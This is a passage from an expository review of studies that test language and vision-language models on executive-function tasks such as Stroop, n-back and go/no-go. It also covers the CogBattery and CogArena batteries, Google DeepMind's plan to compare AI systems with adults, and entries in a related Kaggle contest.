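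Hu's design leaves a small difference in the number of possible answers. A congruent first word uses one of the six colours, leaving five that could be the second ink, while an incongruent first word uses two and leaves four. A participant who knew that colours never recurred could guess slightly better after an incongruent word. The models had little chance to learn this, and the difference between one in five and one in four is far too small to explain a drop in errors from 17.5% to 2.5%.

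A more serious problem, which Hu acknowledges, is that the first word may clarify the task. If the first word was RED in red ink, the model's answer, "red", is correct for both reading words and naming inks. If it was RED in blue ink and the model answered "blue", that answer shows that the task is to name inks. Models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier answers, as Hu and Lewis found when models doing n-back tasks drifted into the wrong task. The second answer could therefore improve without anything like an increase in effort.

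Showing the models solved examples before each image would help to separate the two explanations. If they had already seen several incongruent words with the correct ink colors, they would hardly need the first word to work out the task. An advantage that still appeared would be much better evidence of adaptation.

### What changed when Hu switched off part of a model

Hu also looked for the source of the effect inside InternVL 3.5 4B. He used transcoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a limited number of active features, many of which respond to something recognisable. No transcoders existed for this model, so he used a set made for Qwen3 4B, the language model that InternVL is built on. He then grouped features that tended to be active together.

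The features that responded to the colour red partly overlapped with those that responded to the written word RED, in both the early and late layers. More features responded to the word in the early layers, and more responded to the colour in the late layers. Hu compares this with the fact that reading is more automatic than colour naming in people. The comparison is loose because the number of features that respond to something does not measure how automatic the response is.

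Another group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when both words were incongruent than when only the second was. Hu set these features to zero and ran the test again.

| Errors on the second word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First word congruent, second incongruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Both words incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed. Hu interprets the group as related to conflict, since its removal harmed only the trials with conflict.

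The result shows that these features help the model answer correctly when word and ink disagree, but not that they detect conflict. A model that could no longer name colours at all would still do well on congruent trials, because reading the word gives the right answer. Coloured rows of X, which contain no word to read, would have revealed such a loss. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests a more general disruption. Removing an unrelated but equally active group of features would have shown how much damage to expect from any such removal.

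The features do not seem to be the source of the adaptation either, because removing them increased the advantage of an incongruent first word. The gap in errors between the two conditions grew from 15 percentage points to more than 38.

### Lists of up to forty words

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. It appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in PNAS Nexus in 2026. The main experiment tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images containing between one and forty words. The models had to either read all the words or name all their ink colours.

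Both models did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer lists in which every word was incongruent. The PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test* and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* give these figures for colour naming.

| All words incongruent | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 91% | 57% | 22% | 15% |
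| GPT-4o, correct words per list | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy | – | – | 76% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct words per list | – | – | 15.2 | 9.6 |

The models did even worse on mixed lists, which combined congruent and incongruent words, and their accuracy on the incongruent words fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on lists of forty words. These figures probably come from the mixed lists. According to Dolan, the models had gone back to reading the words. A model that had lost its place and was naming colours at random would score above 1%.

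According to TechRadar's report on the paper, people stay about 95% accurate in colour naming even when the test lasts up to an hour. That is much longer than it takes to name the colours of forty words, and the procedure differs from sending a model one image and asking for the whole list at once. The comparison therefore supports a large difference between people and these two models, but not a precise one.

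Besides inhibition, a long list requires the model to find each word, keep its place and see small patches of colour. The experiment included good controls for these demands. In addition to congruent, incongruent and mixed lists, Patel and colleagues used neutral words related to offices and strings such as XXXX. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that accuracy on congruent lists remained excellent as the lists grew and that word reading was nearly perfect.

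Reading is enough to produce both of those results, so they alone would not prove that the models could name colours in a long list. The strings of X are a better test because they contain no colour word to read, and Patel told Dolan that accuracy on them was nearly perfect. The models could therefore see the inks and match them to their positions, so the failure must have something to do with the misleading words. This makes the study stronger than most image-based tests of flexibility, in which a low score could come from poor vision.

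### Why accuracy may fall along the list

GPT-4o's accuracy fell steeply as the lists grew longer, because it named about five ink colors correctly whether the list had 5 words or 40. A model that began by naming ink colors and switched to reading the words after about five would produce these scores.

Such a switch could plausibly happen because each time the model reads a word instead of naming its colour, it adds an example of reading for it to continue. Gemma 2 27B's 1-back answers led to more of them in the n-back task in much the same way. This explanation also fits the mixed lists, where every congruent word adds an answer consistent with both reading and colour naming. It predicts no collapse on the strings of X, which contain no words to read.

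Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits less well. It got about 15 words right in lists of 20 but fewer than 10 in lists of 40, so the longer list seems to have lowered its accuracy before the twentieth word. Averages can also mislead, because GPT-4o might have named every ink color correctly in a few lists and none in the rest.

Measuring accuracy at each position in the list would help show whether drift is the cause. If it is, a model should name the ink colors of the first five words in a 40-word list about as accurately as those in a five-word list. Researchers could also ask for one ink color at a time, each in a new conversation with the same image. If the model then did well on the fortieth word, that would mean its earlier answers had caused the errors, rather than the number of words in view.

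In January 2025, Patel and colleagues also sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right. The researchers conclude that recognising the task is not enough to resolve the conflict. A single conversation is weak evidence, but people can also understand a task and still fail it, like the 3-year-olds who could state a new sorting rule but still followed the old one.

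### Does conflict make the models try harder?

The abstract describes the collapse as a failure to increase control as interference rises. This seems to contradict Hu's finding that models did better after a conflict. The studies used different models, and Hu's images contained only two words, so both results could be true.

The models behaved more like people on the mixed lists. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more trouble with incongruent words when congruent words surrounded them than when the whole list was incongruent. In people, interference is likewise smaller when most of the words in a list are incongruent. *Robust evidence for proactive conflict adaptation in the proportion-congruent paradigm* examines this effect, which psychologists often explain as greater control when conflict is frequent. By that standard, the models Patel and colleagues tested showed a form of adaptation,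 though it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

The models' earlier answers can explain both findings without a mechanism that detects conflict and responds to it, so the findings do not show that the models made extra effort. A correct answer to an incongruent word shows that the task is to name the ink, while a correct answer to a congruent word would be the same if the task were to read the word. On this account, Hu's models improved because the first answer had made the task clearer, and the models in the mixed lists failed because many of their answers had left it unclear.

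The results of Wang and colleagues are also more compatible with the collapse than the two conclusions suggest. Their standard task requires one answer about one image, and the average model was right 93% of the time despite the conflict. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on lists of five words. Both results suggest that many models from this period could follow the instruction briefly. Only the long lists tested whether models could keep following it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not.

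### Code, reasoning and the limits of an architecture

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only slight improvements over the older models. The exception was GPT-5 in its Thinking mode, which could write and run a program to complete the task without errors. Such a program presumably measures the colour of the pixels directly, so the meaning of the words doesn't affect the result.

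Patel argues that this defeats the purpose of the test, and compares it to blurring your vision to avoid reading the words. The argument is convincing for code, because the program removes the conflict the test is supposed to create. A correct answer then shows that the system can solve the problem but does not measure inhibition.

Patel also rejects chain of thought as a way of avoiding the task, but the case for this is weaker. A model that reasons in writing about each word still receives both the word and its ink color, and must still report the right one. People also take longer over incongruent words. Written reasoning is one of the few ways a model can spend more computation on a difficult item, so a test that forbids it denies models the extra time that people are allowed. Reporting results with and without reasoning, and excluding only the use of tools, would be more informative.

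Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture. They argue that a transformer's attention can reduce the weight of a distracting word but that it has no separate mechanism to enforce a goal and suppress the competing response. The agent that Moskovitz and colleagues trained on the Stroop task had something like this, a second network that could override the default. Patel's group has begun exploring how to build executive control into language models.

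The failures of five models cannot show that transformers in general have this limit. A limit of the architecture would apply to any set of weights that training could produce, so a single transformer that reliably named the ink colors in long lists, without using code, would refute the claim. To support it, researchers would need a mathematical argument or evidence that transformers still fail after training on the task. N-back results are a reason for caution, since the limit that Gong and Zhang attributed to attention nearly vanished in most of their slightly larger networks.

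In his interview with Dolan, Patel takes a milder position than the one in the abstract. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he says, and he expects that more training data would let them handle longer lists. But he objects that such a model would have learned one task through sheer exposure and would still lack a general form of control.

Researchers could test this narrower claim by training a model to name the inks in long lists and then giving it a different conflict, such as the mislabelled objects that Wang and colleagues used. If it resisted the labels better than before, the training would have improved more than one skill. People might not meet a very strict standard of generality either, since the experiment with arbitrary colour names for shapes showed that their interference depends on what they have practised.

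The collapse on the word-list test is well documented for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and less thoroughly documented for the three models in the follow-up. No results appear to have been published for models released after September 2025, so it is unknown whether current models also collapse.

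## Thirteen tasks compared with human data, condition by condition

NeuroCognition's ten models were too few to show whether different executive tasks measure different abilities in language models. *CogBattery*, which Hou and colleagues released in July 2026 and revised in November, tests 54 open-weight models from 23 families (series such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 2). It compares their results on each of 13 text tasks with human data from the task's source study. Six tasks test executive functions: digit span, operation span and n-back for working memory, and Stroop, flanker and go/no-go for inhibition, which the researchers call cognitive control.

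*CogArena* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a closely related study that tests up to 55 models on 13 tasks. It examines in more detail than *CogBattery* whether the scores reflect separate abilities, but *CogBattery* is the better source on how models compare with people.

### Giving models the trials that people had

In *CogBattery*, the models worked through trial sequences that human participants had already completed. The mix of trials affects the score. For example, a 2-back sequence with many lures is harder than one with few, so a model and a person given different sequences may score differently for that reason alone.

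The human data for digit span, n-back, Stroop, flanker and go/no-go come from *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), in which people completed a wide range of tasks and questionnaires. *CogArena* found comparable human accuracy data for only two of the 13 tasks, neither of which tests executive function, and its n-back norms came from 3,722 children and adolescents.

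Comparing one condition at a time also prevents opposite differences from cancelling out. Suppose people get 90% of short backward digit lists right and 40% of long forward lists, while a model gets 40% and 90%. Both average 65%, although they do poorly on different conditions.

The models' test differed slightly from the human one, even with identical sequences. Earlier trials stayed visible to the models, and they had no time limit. In the Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the coloured ink, so a model had to choose the correct one of two written words.

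Answers that fit no permitted response also make scores hard to interpret. *CogArena* counted these answers as errors when calculating n-back accuracy but excluded them when calculating d-prime. Five models gave too few usable answers for a d-prime score, so the researchers assigned them the average of the other models' scores. Such a model can therefore have very low accuracy and an ordinary d-prime, and neither score is much evidence about its memory.

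### Why the families matter

The results from the 54 models are not independent evidence, because models in the same family share much of their design and training data and tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of results from 71 models, the average was 60%. For two related Llama models, one of which also accepts images, it was 97%.

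*CogBattery* therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole families. A program draws 23 families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes every model from each. It then recalculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these results. If one large family is responsible for an effect, the result will vary a lot with how often that family is drawn, and the interval will be wide.

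Grouping related models can change a conclusion. In *CogArena*, 15 of 20 models did worse at n-back as *n* rose, a statistically significant result if each model counts separately. When the researchers grouped the models into ten families, only seven families showed the effect, and it was no longer significant.

### Similar effects, different errors

Models and people often found the same conditions harder in *CogBattery*, but the size and pattern of their errors could be very different.

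| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary non-targets | 0.328 | 0.071 |
| Stroop: accuracy on congruent trials | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| Stroop: accuracy on incongruent trials | 0.555 | 0.925 |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 0.254 | 0.214 |

On the 2-back task, lures caused extra false alarms in both people and models. But the models also answered "match" to 32.8% of ordinary non-targets, compared with 7.1% for people. At a hit rate of 0.80, these false-alarm rates give a d-prime of about 1.3 for models and 2.3 for people. Models and people can therefore show a similar lure effect even when they differ greatly in how well they tell matches from non-matches.

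A model that did 1-back by mistake, comparing each letter with the one just before it, would wrongly accept some lures but correctly reject ordinary non-targets, so this mistake would not explain the extra errors. Guessing, a general preference for "match", or treating any letter seen earlier as a match would fit better. Language models also don't always make so many of these errors. In Gong's experiment, where 15 models saw solved examples first, the median rate was only 4%.

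On the Stroop task, conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. Accuracy misses most of the effect on people, which appears in their reaction times. Even so, the models' score of 0.555 is poor for a choice between two written labels, and suggests that many of them had trouble following the instruction to report the colour.

*CogArena* shows how much the result depends on the conversion to text. In its Stroop task, the model counts repetitions of a number word. The example prompt states that the word "ONE" appears seven times, followed by the repetitions and a question about how many times it appears. Average accuracy was about 92%, and conflicting words lowered performance enough to meet the researchers' criterion in only 7 of 20 models. This is unsurprising, since the prompt gives the answer before the question. All five vision-language models that gave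 usable answers to an image version showed the usual congruency effect.

The flanker effect was more consistent. In *CogArena*, 18 of 20 models and all ten families did worse when the surrounding letters conflicted with the central one. In a typical item, models saw "K K K S K K K" and had to name the centre letter. Most models scored near the top of the scale, so the effect was usually not large. As in the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, the effect could come from trouble finding the centre letter.

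Digit span produced the clearest difference in what models and people find hard. In *CogBattery*, models did better than people on long forward lists and worse on short backward ones. This fits the results of de Langis and colleagues, whose models copied long lists easily but had trouble reversing them. A single digit-span score would combine the human weakness on long forward lists with the model weakness on short backward ones, even though models and people barely share either weakness.

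Operation span is harder to compare with human data. In each round of the *CogArena* task, a model checked a sum such as (2 × 9) − 6 = 12 and received a letter to remember. After several rounds, it had to recall all the letters. The models averaged 69.2%, but human studies usually report how many items a person can remember, so this percentage has no direct human equivalent. Reading the models' answers in a different way also changed their scores noticeably.

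### Go/no-go without time pressure

Go/no-go gives the closest match in the table, with false-alarm rates of 0.254 for models and 0.214 for people. This does not show that their inhibition is similar, because the errors may have different causes. People make false alarms because they are responding quickly and "go" is the usual answer. The models had no time limit, and their training had not necessarily given them a habit of answering "go". Their false alarms may have come from misreading the rule or copying the most common earlier answer.

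The average may also describe few individual models. If a quarter of the models answered "go" on every no-go trial and the rest never did, the average would be 0.25, but no model would behave like a person. *CogArena* gives some reason to suspect such large differences between models. Its go/no-go scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 and rose with model size more strongly than scores on any other task (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.74).

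Accuracy is an especially poor measure on the go/no-go task. In *CogArena*, the model had to answer "GO" to items of clothing and "NO-GO" to furniture. "GO" was correct on 42 of the 50 trials, so a model that always gave that answer would score 84% without following the rule. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 80% on this task and 4% on digit span. Its go/no-go score is very weak evidence that it could inhibit a response. *CogBattery* reports false alarms separately, which exposes this strategy because a model that always answers "go" has a false-alarm rate of 1.

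### Which models the averages describe

All 54 models in *CogBattery* have openly available weights, and the largest has 141 billion parameters. Only three reasoned before answering, so the averages are weak evidence about reasoning models. Even if those three had been perfect on incongruent Stroop trials, the simple average for the other 51 would be 0.53, compared with 0.555 for all 54.

Written reasoning could change several of these results, as it did on the flanker task used by de Langis and colleagues. But three models are too few to estimate such an effect across model families, and they may differ from the others in ways other than their reasoning.

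The human comparisons therefore should not be applied to current commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for example, beat the human average in the n-back experiment by Wang, Tomlin and colleagues. *CogBattery* is more useful for showing how errors vary across many open models and for studying which tasks produce related results.

### Two shared dimensions

To study how the tasks relate, researchers arrange the scores in a table with one row for each model and one column for each task. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two columns are correlated. A small number of shared dimensions may then account for many of the correlations. *CogBattery* found two. With two dimensions, the approximate score of a model on a task is

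score = *m* + *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

Here *m* is the average score on the task. A model's *x* and *y* are the same on every task, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the task depends on each dimension. For instance, if a task has an average of 0.60, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = −0.05, then a model with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 has a predicted score of 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.65.

The calculation does not show what the dimensions are. Two dimensions could as easily be general competence and the ability to keep to an answer format as working memory and cognitive control.

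In *CogArena*, 77 of the 78 correlations between pairs of tasks were positive. One dimension explained 49.8% of the variation in scores. It was close to a measure of overall performance, with a correlation of .99 with models' average accuracy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ordinary AI benchmarks, where one dimension explained 90% of the variation across five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, though with only 19 models. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac put the share at 66%.

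*CogArena* found a second dimension after replacing accuracy on seven tasks with measures closer to those psychologists use, such as d-prime for n-back and the congruency effect for flanker. This dimension grouped n-back with flanker, although n-back is supposed to measure working memory and flanker is supposed to measure control. The researchers concluded that it mostly separated tasks scored by differences or d-prime from those scored by accuracy, so a second dimension can come from the scoring method.

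### Predicting a family the analysis has not seen

If "working memory" is a separate ability in these models, a model's scores on digit span and operation span should help predict its n-back score beyond what its general level predicts. The safest test uses models from a family that was not used to fit the prediction, because similarities between related models could make the prediction look more accurate than it is.

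When Gemma 2 is the family left out, for example, the researchers use the other families to learn how n-back scores relate to overall performance, then predict Gemma 2's n-back score from its overall performance. They then check whether adding its results on the other working-memory tasks improves the prediction. They repeat this for every family and every task.

In *CogArena*, the added information did not help. The typical prediction error rose by 1.8%, with a 95% interval from a 6.3% increase to a 2.0% decrease, and predictions improved for only 3 of the 13 tasks. *CogBattery* also compared the theoretical groups with random groups of tasks. This control is useful because nearly all the tasks are correlated, so even an arbitrary group may improve a prediction. The "working memory" and "cognitive control" groups predicted no better than the random ones.

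One likely reason is that tasks with the same label can require different things from a model. Forward digit span requires copying, while n-back requires finding the letter a fixed number of positions back and avoiding lures. Finding the central letter in a flanker string may have more in common with n-back than with deciding whether a word names clothing. Most of the tasks also require the model to follow unusual instructions and answer in a set form, whatever ability they are meant to measure.

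*CogArena* found some sign of grouping among its tasks. Tasks in the same group had an average correlation of .496, compared with .415 for tasks in different groups. But the 95% interval for the difference of .081, calculated by resampling model families, included zero (−.012 to .145). The difference nearly vanished when models were compared only with others in the same family, and it became slightly negative with the alternative scores.

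This does not rule out a weak separation. The researchers simulated groups of various strengths to see how often their main test would detect them. It detected a built-in correlation advantage of .15 in 92% of simulations, one of .10 in 42%, and one of .05 in 1%. A weak effect is even harder to detect in groups of two or three tasks.

### Hints aimed at one ability

*CogArena* also includes an experiment that does not depend on correlations between models. If the groups are real, help with working memory should improve performance on working-memory tasks more than on others. The researchers wrote five kinds of hint, one for each of their proposed abilities. The working-memory hint, for example, was to keep an ordered list, and the hint for control was to rehearse the rule. They tested 12 models from six families on every task with each kind of hint, and with an irrelevant hint of similar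 length for comparison.

For each hint, they calculated

selectivity = average gain on matching tasks − average gain on other tasks

The working-memory hint improved performance on working-memory tasks by 4.5 percentage points more than on other tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own after correction for testing five hints. For the control hint, the difference was 0.4 points. The average difference across all five hints was 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.6. With a second wording, the difference was 1.3 points, and the interval included zero.

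These effects are small, and an ordered list may help with memory tasks simply because it gives the model written notes. Accuracy averaged 0.8 points lower with the hints than without. The project had set nine conditions in advance for accepting the five abilities as distinct, and the results met six of them.

### What this means for the three functions

Working memory, inhibition and cognitive flexibility may still describe people well. Miyake and colleagues derived these three factors from differences among students, who share the same basic brain structure. Language models differ far more from one another, and their differences in size and training can raise or lower scores on nearly every task. A general dimension would then dominate even if each model used distinct processes for memory and control.

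The six executive tasks also do not test flexibility, so they could show whether working memory separates from inhibition, but not whether either separates from set shifting or task switching. *CogArena* tested card sorting only in a pilot with four models with tool access, whose average score was 25%.

Psychologists do not agree on the structure of executive functions in people either. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* describes a later version of the model that has a common factor for all executive functions and separate factors for updating and shifting, but none for inhibition. It also reviews growing doubts that inhibition tasks measure stable differences between people. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, also question whether the three-factor model is adequate. If the common factor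 in people is mostly speed, as the first paper argues, tests that record only accuracy could not reproduce it in models.

The findings are evidence against using these tasks to give a model separate scores for "working memory" and "cognitive control". A good score also doesn't show that a model will have more self-control in everyday use, since Eisenberg and colleagues found little relationship even in people between task results and questionnaires about self-regulation. A narrower result, such as the false-alarm rate on ordinary 2-back non-targets, is easier to defend because it doesn't require assuming that different tasks measure the same thing.

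### Batteries with a different scope

Two other projects have similar names but overlap less with this topic than readers might expect. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) uses seven tasks about learning and decisions, such as choosing between uncertain rewards and deciding when to stop inflating a balloon that might burst. None is a standard executive-function test. In the task closest to set shifting, a model chooses between two options whose rewards swap every few trials, but *CogBench* uses it mainly to measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

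The preprint tested 35 models, including GPT-4 and Claude-1, and the version Coda-Forno and colleagues published later that year tested 40. They scaled each result so that random choice scored 0 and the average person scored 1, and their statistical analysis accounted for some models being derived from others. As in *CogBattery*, models could match or outperform people while behaving differently. In one task, nearly all of the seven best-known models earned more than people, but most of them explored less.

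*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, by Cui, Jiang and colleagues, introduces CogProbe, which divides reasoning into 16 "cognitive operations" and tests them in English, Chinese and Spanish. CogProbe has more than 30,000 items, but the paper tests only four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Plus and GPT-4.1) and gives no human results for the same items. In the test of "working memory update", the model answers a question, reflects on its reasoning and may revise the answer, and another model scores the result. This test is unrelated to span or n-back tasks.

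CogProbe's designers describe its operations as independent of one another. *CogArena* tested a similar assumption about its own groups and could not confirm it, and four models would be far too few to test CogProbe's. Each score can still be useful on its own. For instance, letting Qwen3-32B reason first raised its accuracy at carrying out rules in English from 0.16 to 0.40, but asking it to reflect on its answers afterwards lowered the score to 0.13.

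*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison, with 258 experiments and 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It includes commercial models, images and videos, and measures how closely a model's answers follow the pattern of human answers. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in average human responses, while the responses of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. But the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, and many have no correct answer. They cannot show whether newer models still make the false alarms and Stroop errors that *CogBattery* found.

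## Google DeepMind's plan to measure executive functions against adults

Most human comparisons so far use small samples, such as NeuroCognition's eleven players, or data from earlier studies. In March 2026, Google DeepMind included a more thorough comparison in its plan to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match the full range of human mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same tests, then reporting what share of the adults each system outperforms.

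Google DeepMind divides cognition into ten abilities. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list comes from research on people, but it describes what a system can do, not how it does it.

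### Working memory in, attention out

Burnell and colleagues summarise executive functions as planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Their appendix lists six components: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between competing responses, and working memory. They give planning more weight than Diamond does, since she treats it as a higher-order function that depends on the three core functions.

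Google DeepMind uses "working memory" to mean manipulating information for a purpose, such as doing the intermediate steps of a calculation. It classes keeping track of information over time as memory, a separate ability. Forward digit span would presumably count as memory, and backward span as an executive function. This division suits language models fairly well, since the open models that de Langis and colleagues tested were far better at copying digits than at reversing them.

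The plan also separates attention from executive functions. Attention includes ignoring distracting sights and shifting focus from one thing to another, although Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists often count such control as an executive function. The distinction is hard to apply to actual tests. A flanker task requires a person to ignore the neighbouring letters, which is attention, and to resolve a conflict between two responses, which is an executive function. Card sorting involves cognitive flexibility, but also shifting attention between features and correcting a strategy after an error, which the plan classes as metacognition.

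Burnell and colleagues do not name any laboratory tasks for executive functions, so whoever builds the tests will have to decide which ability each task counts toward. Depending on that decision, a model that sorts cards badly could get a low score in any of three abilities.

They mention large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, but do not mention executive functions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement on Google's blog a day later, Burnell and Kelly (2026) included executive functions among the five abilities with the largest gaps. The two lists are compatible because the first gave only examples, but neither specifies which executive-function tests are missing.

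### From test scores to percentiles

The first of the protocol's three steps is to test each system on many tasks for every ability. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, and the test items should be private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want a mixture of formats, including text and images. This would help avoid mistaking poor vision for inflexibility in a model like Grok 4.1 Fast, which sorted cards well when they were presented as text but badly when they were presented as pictures.

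In the second step, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the United States), so percentiles are relative to that group rather than to all adults. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because they want to know how well systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling.

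The third step places each system within the range of human scores for each ability. Suppose 1,000 adults and a system take the same set of executive-function tests, and the system gets these invented scores out of 100.

| Component | System's score | Adults who scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 100 | 990 |
| Goal maintenance | 98 | 900 |
| Planning | 96 | 940 |
| Inhibitory control | 90 | 600 |
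| Conflict resolution | 80 | 450 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 40 | 10 |

The system's average is 84. If 730 of the adults have a lower average, the system is at the 73rd percentile for executive functions. A profile that reports only one score per ability would not show the system's weakness in flexibility, where 99% of the adults did at least as well.

The percentile can also be unstable. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of about 70 to 76, and the system may score differently on a second attempt. If it averaged 81, and 150 adults had averages from 81 up to 84, it would fall to the 58th percentile. Burnell and colleagues want each profile to show the uncertainty from variation between runs, the quality of the tasks and doubts about whether the tasks measure the intended abilities.

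Google DeepMind's researchers write that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each ability separately, but it does not follow that the system matches half of the people on all ten at once. A system just above the median on every ability outperforms a person on all ten only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

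Most healthy adults score close to 100% on the simpler executive tasks, so a few errors can change a system's ranking considerably. Reaction times would separate people better, but Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it separately.

### Two hundred thousand dollars for new tests

To get more tests, DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The five tracks were executive functions, attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The prizes came to $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

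nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had written another of the grand-prize entries. It offers no evidence beyond those readers' reactions, and AI-written text would not by itself make a test invalid. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kang and Aaron (2026), who work on Kaggle's benchmarks, maintain that judging creativity still requires human experts and that getting them to agree takes work.

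Turn Bench, a set of eight simple games, was one of the winners in the executive-functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes the games. In the four farm games, the model can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the model may need a different strategy. The program counts a win as soon as the model makes the right change, because models that did so nearly always went on to win. The score therefore focuses on flexibility and doesn't test whether the model would have kept to the new plan.

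In one game where the change was not announced, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It recognized the problem, writing that this was "a critical mistake", but failed to act on it. It concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

The four battle games resemble a simplified Pokémon fight between two teams of three creatures. The player has to discover which creatures are strong against which others, and in some games these strengths later reverse. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until about turn 13. After the strengths reversed, it explored too little and stayed with poor match-ups.

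The designer suggests that Qwen3-30B lacked both the working memory to remember what had worked and the flexibility to adapt. The second explanation is more convincing, because the text sent to the model grew with every turn and the early result was probably still in its context window. The extra testing looks more like a bad decision about when to stop exploring than a failure of memory.

All five people who tried the battle games found them quite trivial, so the rules themselves were probably not too complicated. The post describes individual failures but gives no overall scores, so it is unclear how common the failures were.

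*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, which is not known to have won. The entry tests planning by asking a model to assign employees to shifts. The optimisation program OR-Tools calculates the best possible schedule, and the model's schedule is scored from 0 to 100 against it. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots.

| | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
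|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |
| All models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 | – |

The models' ranking depends on the size of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 came last of these four on small and medium schedules but second on large ones. The entry's author takes the decline on larger schedules as a sign of where each model's planning ability runs out. That may be part of it, but larger schedules also require much longer answers and more checking of constraints, so a model could plan well and still lose marks for mistakes.

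*ExProf-Bench*, by gedp, is closer to clinical testing. It tests 33 models on 150 items based on concepts from neuropsychology, and fixed programs score the answers. There are six tasks, so each would have only 25 items if they were evenly divided. A model that gets 80% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 64% to 96% on 25 items, which is too wide a range for a detailed profile of one model.

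### No human baseline so far

By early December 2026, DeepMind appeared not to have published human baselines for the ten abilities or a completed profile of any system. The company did release another test on Kaggle, which Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity's First Exam*. The test has 544 easy questions about text and images. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

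*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exam made up of 136 families of four related questions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on repeated attempts. The best five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they passed only 85.6% of families. Researchers setting a human baseline would therefore need to specify whether people and systems get credit for one correct answer or for consistent ones.

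The exam is a poor substitute for the planned measure of executive functions because visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Its scores may depend more on how well models see than on how well they control their responses.

### What the authors concede

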